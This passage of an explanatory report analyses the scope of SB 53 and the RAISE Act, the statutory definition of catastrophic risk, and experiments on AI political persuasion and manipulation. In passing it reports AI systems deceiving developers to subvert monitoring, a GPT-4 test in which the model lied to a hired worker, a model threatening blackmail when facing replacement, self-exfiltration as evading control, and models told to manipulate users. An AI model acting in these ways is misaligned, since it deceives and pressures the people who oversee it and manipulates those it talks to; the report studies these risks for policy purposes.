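# Advanced-AI Risks Outside the Harm Categories of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

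## What do SB 53 and the RAISE Act require, and of whom?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53, or SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) regulate the companies that train the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Both laws require these companies to publish basic facts about each model they release and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The largest companies must also explain publicly how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". Both laws define this, roughly, as the risk of mass casualties or very large property damage from a single incident in which a model does one of three listed things. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has not enacted a similar law, although a draft Senate bill would override state AI laws, according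 to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

### How the two laws came about

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, undergo yearly outside audits and keep the ability to shut the models down promptly (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system and ignored whether the system was being used in a high-risk setting (excerpted in Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024).

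Newsom then convened a working group led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Its final report, published on 17 June 2025, endorsed no particular bill and recommended a "trust, but verify" approach. Three weeks later Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 1047, announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he had rebuilt a narrower bill, SB 53, around the report's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and his announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), credits the report as the basis of the law.

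New York first passed a stricter law, then loosened it. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment became law on 27 March 2026 and replaced the original text with one that takes most of its definitions and duties from SB 53. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, compares the versions and lists what New York dropped: a yearly independent audit, a ban on deploying any model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", whistleblower protections, and maximum fines ten times as high as the present ones. Illinois has since enacted a similar law.

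### Which developers the laws cover

The two statutes use almost identical words to define the companies they cover. This comparison is based on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted Californian text, and the bill text from the New York State Senate. Both statutes define a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a **frontier model** if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Cooley points out that later training can therefore push a model over the threshold even if the original run stayed below it.

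A **frontier developer** is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, so a company can qualify before it has a finished product. It is a **large frontier developer** if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Because affiliates' revenues are included, a small laboratory inside a big company counts as large. An independent start-up that raises enough money to train a model with more than 10^26 operations but has little revenue does not count as large, so it has only the shorter list of duties described below.

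Most businesses that work with AI fall outside both laws. Companies that only use, host or build applications on models developed by others are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts both academic research at accredited colleges in the state and Empire AI, a public-private research consortium. SB 53 has no such exemptions and no express territorial limit.

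SB 53's threshold is a fixed number of computing operations, which will become outdated, as California's legislature foresaw. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department does not have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk".

### What developers must publish and report

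The heaviest duty applies only to large frontier developers. Each must write, publish, implement and comply with a **frontier AI framework**, a document that sets out its procedures for managing catastrophic risk. Both statutes list ten topics that the framework must address. These include how the company sets the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house. The framework must also explain how the company protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) from theft, and it must cover catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its own models. The company must send summaries of any assessments of that internal-use risk to the state, normally every three months.

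SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten topics, while the amended RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's wording may make it easier for the state's regulator to challenge a vague document. In both states the developer must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Neither statute forbids changes that weaken the framework.

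Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a **transparency report** before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include all this in the system card or model card that companies already tend to publish with a release. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish a report for a model it keeps in-house. Companies may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but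 they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, so far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

Frontier developers of any size must also report **critical safety incidents**, of which both laws recognise four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
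- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception case can be reportable before anyone is harmed, and the developer must still judge whether catastrophic risk has increased. A theft of model weights that injures no one is not a critical safety incident for reporting purposes, even if the model is valuable.

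The two states set different reporting deadlines and count them from different points. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, while New York's runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. New York's rule leaves less room for a long internal inquiry before reporting. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests. Each instead produces an anonymised yearly summary for its governor and legislature, due from January 2027 in California and from January 2028 in New York.

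Both laws also forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement does not violate the ban if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
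|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
| Body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Body that sues for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General |
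| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, and a fee |
| Whistleblower rules specific to frontier AI | Yes, for "covered employees" | None |

### Who enforces the laws

In both states, only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties. Large frontier developers risk a penalty if they fail to publish or send a required document, fail to report an incident, make a forbidden statement or fail to follow their own framework. The amounts are small for companies of this size, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company liable to pay it. The penalty sections of both statutes apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under those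 sections.

New York's regulator has more powers than California's. The office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules, including additional reporting requirements, whereas SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power. The New York office can also fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement, which names the company's main owners and contact persons. The office was still new in late 2026. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire* (Spangler, 2026) reported that hire in September, and *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the office had opened registration by mid-November. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced the enforcement unit, whose duties also include investigating potential harms and helping to develop policy, according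 to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

### Which employees can safely report a danger

Regulators rely on companies' own reports, and employees are the obvious source for what those reports leave out. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who discloses certain information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the disclosure, and share disclosures with officers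 and directors each quarter. If an employee shows in court that a protected disclosure contributed to a reprisal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

These protections are strong, but few people qualify for them. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who trains models, or a lawyer who sees an alarming memo, probably would not count. The version of the bill that Senator Scott Wiener described in July 2025 protected employees and contractors generally, but late amendments narrowed eligibility (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower statute when they report a breach of the law.

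New York has no whistleblower protection specific to frontier AI, because the March 2026 rewrite removed the original section, which had extended to contractors and corporate officers. The Attorney General has nevertheless asked for tips, and Fingerlakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) describes an alert that directs workers to a secure portal for anonymous complaints.

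### Disclosure without approval

Neither law requires a developer to get the state's approval before it trains or releases a model. New York's disclosure statement comes closest, because a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without one, but the statement covers the company's identity and ownership, not the safety of its models. Each company chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards, and the state can penalise it for departing from what it wrote. On a literal reading, a framework need only describe the company's approach to outside assessment, so a company that uses little outside assessment could comply by saying so. Two newer Californian laws set up credentialed verifiers and a registry of AI auditors, but Moses notes that neither requires developers to be audited.

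The case for relying on disclosure is that legislators do not yet know enough to write good prescriptive rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that early rules on a fast-moving technology may entrench the wrong policy while delay leaves people exposed, and that mandatory disclosure gives legislators evidence for better rules later. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Moses objects that developers' own risk reports understate threats and omit important information. California's government has moved towards the critics' position. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations, issued on 18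 November, for baseline standards set by the state, compulsory independent testing and power to order an emergency shutdown. These are still proposals, and SB 53 remains a disclosure law for now.

The definition of catastrophic risk largely determines which dangers a company must examine, because the framework, the risk assessments, two of the four kinds of critical safety incident and much of the whistleblower protection all refer to that term. The definition's list of things a model might do omits four prominent risks. Large-scale manipulation is the use of AI to change many people's beliefs or behaviour by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses. Concentration of power means that AI gives one person, company or faction, lawfully or through a coup, control that others can no longer check. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state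 as AI replaces the people those systems depend on. Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, train and test new AI systems, which could set off a feedback loop of ever faster improvement.

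## What must a harm look like to count as a catastrophic risk?

A possible AI disaster counts as a catastrophic risk under SB 53 and the RAISE Act only if it meets every condition in the laws' definition. If it fails one, neither law requires the developer to assess it, however many people it could hurt. The definition is worded the same way in AGORA's copy of the California statute and in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote New York's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) also calls the two definitions identical.

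### The definition as a formula

The conditions are as follows, with a letter for each:

- F: the risk is foreseeable and material. Nobody need have been hurt yet. Neither law gives a probability at which a risk becomes "material".
- D: the risk comes from the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model. This covers models that the company never releases.
- C: that activity would materially contribute to the harm. It need not be the only cause or the main one.
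- N or P: more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury (N), or damage to or loss of property exceeds $1 billion (P).
- S: the harm arises from a single incident.
- B1, B2 or B3: in that incident a frontier model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (B1); or it acts with no meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it (B2); or it evades the control of its developer or user (B3).
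- Not E1, E2 or E3: the risk does not come from publicly available information (E1), lawful activity of the federal government (E2), or a combination of the model with other software in which the model did not materially contribute to the harm (E3).

In short:

Catastrophic risk = F and D and C and (N or P) and S and (B1 or B2 or B3) and not (E1 or E2 or E3)

A disaster must meet either the casualty half or the property-damage half of the harm threshold in full. One that kills 40 people and causes $900 million in property damage meets neither. Deaths and serious injuries probably count together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would be enough, although neither law defines "serious injury".

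Property may be tangible or intangible, so it should include data and trade secrets as well as buildings. However, under a separate section of each law, a loss in the value of equity does not count as damage to or loss of property. That section mentions only equity, so it is unclear whether a fall in the price of bonds or cryptocurrency could count.

The exclusion for public information applies only if the information is accessible "in a substantially similar form" from something other than a foundation model. A model that repeats a recipe from a chemistry textbook therefore creates no catastrophic risk by doing so, but a recipe available only from a rival company's chatbot would still count. A harder case is a model that assembles scattered public facts into a working protocol. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis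 for a hearing on 11 September, contrasts a search engine, which might point someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model, which can synthesise that information and guide the person through manufacture. This suggests that the assembled protocol is not "substantially similar" to its sources. The exclusion also covers only information, so it does not apply to a model that carries out an attack itself, even if the techniques are in public manuals.

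The federal exclusion covers only lawful activity and does not extend to state or foreign governments. The exclusion for other software adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution. New York's law separately preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm. A developer can make that argument once the state alleges a violation, but it does not narrow what the developer must assess beforehand.

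SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a slightly wider definition of catastrophic risk. It covers any foundation model instead of only frontier models, so a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk from a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

### How the list took its present form

The statutes do not define several of their most important phrases, and earlier drafts are some of the best evidence of what they mean. The first draft, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, was more open-ended and regulated "critical harm" instead of catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists three specific kinds of critical harm, involving weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes by a model under limited human oversight. It then adds a residual clause: "Other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity". A California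 Senate Judiciary Committee analysis from earlier that year shows that the bill already contained a similar clause about "comparably severe threats".

The residual clause did not require any particular behaviour by the model, so a new, unlisted way of killing thousands of people would have counted. It was less clear whether the clause covered harms that kill nobody, such as a rigged election. Courts often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things like the specific items before them, which here were violent or destructive. In the comments on *Guide to SB 1047*, one person argued that judges could easily stretch the clause, while another was confident that they would keep to the text.

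New York's original RAISE Act dropped the residual clause but was broad in other ways. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) set the threshold for critical harm at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or damages of $1 billion. The harm had to result from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by a model, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human committed it. The second category covered far more crimes than the present four, and the harm did not have to come from a single incident.

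The Act now requires only a material contribution to the harm, but the original version set a stricter causal test for cases where a person used a model to do harm. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and the developer had to have been reasonably able to prevent or mitigate it.

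SB 53 was also broader in July 2025 than when it passed. The committee's earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) and prepared for a hearing on 16 July, describes a version with four "dangerous capabilities". One was to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no limit on human involvement. Another covered extortion, theft and any "serious or violent felony" committed with "limited human intervention". The casualty threshold was more than 100 people, and the harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". At the hearing, the bill's author agreed to lower the threshold to 50 and to name murder and assault among the crimes.

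| | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | Original RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53, 8 July 2025 | Both laws today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", no number | 100 or more | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial threshold | $500 million or more, except for weapons | $1 billion or more | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Several events taken together | A "series of cyberattacks" counts | No single-incident condition | Scheme or course of conduct counts | Single incident only |
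| Helping a person with a cyberattack | Precise instructions count | Not listed | Counts | Not listed |
| Crimes by the model | Any needing intent, recklessness or gross negligence | The same | Extortion, theft, any serious or violent felony | Murder, assault, extortion, theft |
| Human role in those crimes | "Limited" | "No meaningful" intervention | "Limited" | "No meaningful" oversight |
| Evading control | Not listed | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
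| Residual clause | Yes | No | No | No |

Business groups visibly influenced the final text. In July, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the definition was contradictory because it listed both a single incident and a scheme or course of conduct, and that the longer phrase vastly expanded the bill. The coalition also asked the bill's author to exclude publicly available data, non-material contributions and, it appears, federal operations, along with blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats. By September, the definition no longer included a scheme or course of conduct, and the bill excluded the first three items. It still covered extortion, theft by false pretense and cyberattacks, but only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The committee's September analysis says that these and other changes were meant to address opponents' concerns.

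New York then adopted the definition in California's law, which City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) calls "weaker." The definition is only partly weaker than the one it replaced. New York gave up its long list of crimes and accepted the single-incident condition, but it also halved its casualty threshold and added evasion of control, which the original Act had mentioned only as something for developers to test.

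Another of those tests disappeared altogether. The original RAISE Act required a developer's testing procedure to evaluate whether its model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that would increase the risk of critical harm, and SB 1047 had a similar requirement. Neither SB 53 nor the current RAISE Act mentions this possibility.

The committee explains the choice of behaviours using what California's expert working group called marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. It argues that each listed behaviour would once have required expert-level knowledge. This explains the inclusion of weapons and cyberattacks reasonably well, but it explains evasion of control poorly, since no older technology did this and human expertise has little to do with it. Nor does it explain what the legislature left out, since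 earlier tools also couldn't persuade millions of people individually.

A simpler explanation is that the list reflects the evidence available at the time. Supporters of the bill quoted the working group's report as finding "unclear but growing evidence" for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. SB 53's findings include the same three examples.

### Three phrases that the laws leave undefined

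#### "Single incident"

On the narrowest reading, an incident is one event at one time and place. A wider reading includes everything that follows from one cause, such as a worm that spreads to 10,000 companies, and the widest treats a whole coordinated campaign as one incident. The drafting history weighs against the widest reading, because the legislature removed language that would have covered such campaigns. But SB 53 instructs courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, and a campaign that one model runs from one instruction could arguably count as a single incident. The middle reading seems the most defensible.

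The phrase limits the number of incidents, not the speed of the harm. If someone releases a pathogen in one afternoon and people die of it for a year, all the deaths arise from one incident. Some companies have used a different test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose framework looks for outcomes that are "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that the effects are immediate or can no longer be prevented. A slow, irreversible decline might meet that company's test but not the statutory one if no particular event caused it.

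In both statutes, "arising from a single incident" comes directly after the words about property, so a lawyer could also argue that the phrase applies only to property damage and that deaths from multiple incidents can be added together. The committee's September analysis applies the phrase to both kinds of harm, which is the more natural reading. A federal bill from July 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), reuses most of the definition but puts a comma before "arising", which makes that reading clearer.

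#### "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"

This phrase applies only to cyberattacks and the four crimes. Conduct appears to fall outside B2 if any one of the three forms of human involvement is present and meaningful. Earlier drafts mostly used "limited" instead of "no meaningful", which would have covered a model that received some direction. New York narrowed its wording too. An earlier State Senate print of the RAISE bill had "limited human intervention", and the version that passed has "no meaningful".

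It can be hard to tell whether human oversight is meaningful. Suppose a criminal tells a model to steal as much money as it can and comes back a week later. The criminal has not supervised the model, and the committee's reference to models that operate with "minimal or no human prompting" suggests that the opening prompt does not count as oversight. If the criminal instead picks each victim and checks each message, the oversight is plainly meaningful. A person who approves hundreds of steps without reading them falls between these cases. That approval probably isn't enough, because the word "meaningful" would have little purpose if it were.

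The phrase also does not distinguish between a supervisor who wants to prevent harm and one who wants to cause it. As a result, a cyberattack closely directed by a criminal falls outside the definition, while the same attack by an unsupervised model falls within it. The gap is smaller in practice, because a developer assesses its model before anyone misuses it. A model that can attack a large network alone can also do so under direction, and the same tests and safeguards will often work for both. The gap matters most for a model that is too weak to run an attack alone but makes a skilled attacker much more effective.

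#### "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

The clearest case is a model that copies itself to an outside server and keeps running after its developer tries to shut it down. The committee's analysis gives milder examples of models evading human oversight, all from tests. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, claimed to have a vision impairment so that a worker hired online would solve a puzzle designed to block bots. An Anthropic model that learned it would be replaced, and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. None of this would be a catastrophic risk without a foreseeable path to mass harm, but it shows the kind of behaviour the drafters knew about.

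Because the phrase covers the developer "or" the user, evading the control of either one should be enough. A model that openly refuses a user's request is, taken literally, not under that user's control, but it probably isn't evading control either, since "evading" suggests escape or circumvention. A thief who copies a model's weights and runs them has taken the model out of the developer's control, but the model itself has not evaded that control.

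Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected in July 2025 that evasion of control was a highly abstract risk without clear technical criteria. The objection has some force, as neither law specifies how long a model must be out of control or how hard it must be to stop. The vagueness also makes B3 the broadest of the listed behaviours. It requires no weapon, no crime and no absence of human supervision. If a model evades control and more than 50 people die in the same incident, how they die is irrelevant. B3 therefore covers some of the same harms as SB 1047's lost residual clause, but not those caused by models that do what someone tells them.

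### Worked cases

The table applies the conditions to invented cases. In each case, the risk is foreseeable and material, the developer's activity contributes materially to the harm, and the model does not evade anyone's control.

| Case | Harm threshold | Single incident | Listed behaviour | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unsupervised model carries out a cyberattack that causes $2 billion in property damage | Met | Yes | Yes (B2) | Yes |
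| A person directs the same attack throughout, using the model as a tool | Met | Yes | No | No |
| A person makes a nerve agent with a model's expert-level help and seriously injures 60 people | Met | Yes | Yes (B1) | Yes |
| An unsupervised model commits 1,000 separate frauds of $5 million each | Met only in total ($5 billion) | Arguably not | Yes (B2) | Doubtful |
| An unsupervised model's cyberattack causes a $1 trillion fall in share prices and no other loss | Not met | Yes | Yes (B2) | No |
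| A fault in a widely used model leads hospitals to give 500 patients fatal doses | Met only in total | Arguably not | No | No |

A person is in charge in both the directed cyberattack and the nerve agent case, but only the nerve agent case counts, because helping someone is a listed behaviour for weapons of mass destruction but not for cyberattacks. Under SB 1047, the directed attack would have counted if the model had given precise instructions and the target had been critical infrastructure. It would also have counted under the July 2025 version of SB 53, and the federal bill would cover some of these cases by adding cyber weapons to the weapons clause.

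In the fraud case, each theft is 0.5% of the financial threshold, so at least 201 of them would have to belong to one incident for the total to exceed $1 billion. A regulator could plausibly argue that the thefts were one incident if the model used one stolen database to commit them all in a weekend. The argument would be very weak if different customers of the same company ran the frauds over a year. The original RAISE Act had no single-incident condition, so this question would not have arisen under it.

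The market crash fails to qualify only because the equity rule excludes share losses. If the attack also destroyed financial records worth $1.1 billion, the records alone would put it over the threshold, and the trillion dollars of share losses would still not count.

### The wrong kind of harm and the wrong route to it

The cases fall outside the definition for two reasons. A fall in share prices is the wrong kind of harm. So are a stolen election, a population that believes falsehoods and a parliament that has lost its power to a company, because none of these is in itself a death, an injury or a loss of property. No amount of such harm reaches the threshold. The hospital deaths and the directed cyberattack are the right kind of harm, and large enough, but they are caused in ways the definition does not cover.

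A legislature could therefore fix some omissions by adding a behaviour to the list. If "helping with a cyberattack" were the fourth item, the $2 billion directed attack would count, because it already meets the harm threshold. Adding "manipulating voters" would not cover a stolen election unless the election also led, in a single incident, to mass casualties or enormous property damage. To cover other stolen elections, the legislature would also have to change the harm threshold.

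A risk can also fail on both grounds, and the committee's September analysis described at least one such risk to California's legislators. It warns that chatbots can be more persuasive than humans, particularly when they have personal information, and that exploiting people this way at scale "could undermine democratic institutions". The same document explains and defends a list that doesn't mention persuasion, so the omission was probably not an accident.

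## Do the laws cover large-scale manipulation?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover manipulation only when it is a means to a harm they list, such as theft by an unsupervised model. Neither law covers a campaign that misleads millions of voters or a model that gradually changes its users' opinions. Experiments show that AI can change people's minds in a single conversation, but there is much less evidence about how it could affect an election or a whole population.

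### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does, and much of it is harmless. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons to weigh, from manipulation, which deliberately bypasses or weakens their ability to reason. Deception is the form of manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. A charity uses rational persuasion when it accurately describes a famine to donors, and deception when it invents one. It can also manipulate donors without lying, for example by seeking out recently bereaved people and playing on their guilt.

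The same researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, distinguish the harm in the process of manipulation from the harm in its outcome. In their view, manipulation wrongs people by undermining their judgement even when it fails, and it harms them further if they then act against their own interests. The two state laws don't cover the first harm, and they cover the second only if people die, suffer serious injury or lose property.

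### How AI could manipulate people at scale

The simplest method of large-scale manipulation is automated conversation. A human canvasser talks to one voter at a time, but according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), the AI agents that some American campaigns used in 2026 can hold thousands of text conversations a day. These agents can respond to what each voter has just said. A model can also fabricate evidence, inventing a statistic or a quotation as quickly as it can find a real one.

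People use companion chatbots for friendship or romance, and over months the chatbots can learn what a user fears and wants. *Artificial Influence* (2023) uses the example of Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot, to argue that future systems could exploit such relationships to persuade people, subtly or openly.

Finally, one operator can run many false accounts that appear to be independent people. A reader who would doubt one stranger may believe 50 who seem to agree. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* of groups of AI agents that imitate human social behaviour. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) reserves the word "swarm" for agents that keep lasting identities, share information, adapt to the responses they get and have some autonomy. People who manage a set of fake accounts themselves with the help of AI are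 running an AI-assisted campaign, not a swarm.

Most of the experiments test short conversations with a single chatbot, so they provide little evidence about companions or swarms, which could be more dangerous.

### What the experiments found

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

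Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Beyond that, the way developers trained and instructed a model mattered more than its size or its knowledge of the user:

- Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points to its effect.
- Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.
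- Personalising the arguments added only 0.4 points on average.
- A second model that picked the most promising of at least 12 draft replies raised a small open model's effect from about 6 to 9 points, which matched one version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition. However, telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods look more like a by-product of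 making many claims than the reason people changed their minds. David Rand, a senior author, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a model starts making things up when it runs out of accurate evidence.

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots before real elections, in a study that *Nature* published the same day. According to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025), they randomly matched 2,306 Americans with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and the participants knew that it would try to persuade them. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) reports larger shifts, of about 10 points among opposition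 voters, in experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) notes that in the American experiment, about a third of the effect remained after a month.

By 2026, AI could beat skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared frontier models with several groups of people across 18,978 conversations. The AI's persuasive effect was 4.6 points larger than that of 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and researched them in advance, and 5.9 points larger than that of professional canvassers. Its advantage over the debaters vanished when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did, so the advantage seems to come from the amount of information it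 delivers. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had lied.

But five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

A change of opinion matters most if people act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which a conversation with AI made people 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, which suggests that AI may be better at mobilising sympathisers than at turning opponents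 into activists.

These studies measured persuasion in general. Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation more directly, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They gave the model a hidden goal. In one condition they told it to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear and guilt, and in another they told it not to deceive anyone. In conversations about public policy, the model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when told to use them and in 8.8% when told not to deceive. The manipulative instructions did not make it better at changing people's views on policy, but they did help on some measures in conversations about finance and health.

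Other studies found small effects or none. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. It covers models only up to early 2025, and seven of its 12 estimates come from single written messages, so it does not contradict the newer experiments. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave Californian voters a neutral chatbot that answered questions from the official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures. It left them better informed but had no clear effect on turnout or on how they voted.

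Outside experiments, the main obstacle is getting people to talk to the chatbot. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group that supported the liberal candidate sent messages from an AI assistant to more than 1.1 million voters, and just over 10,000 (about 1%) replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Rand estimated that roughly one in 25 American participants in the *Nature* study changed their voting intention (reported in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*). At that rate, 10,000 conversations would change about 400 intentions, or 0.04% of the people who received a message. This estimate is high, since some of those who replied probably did not have a full conversation. An effect of this size could decide only a very close race.

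### Three cases under the definition

#### An autonomous fraud campaign

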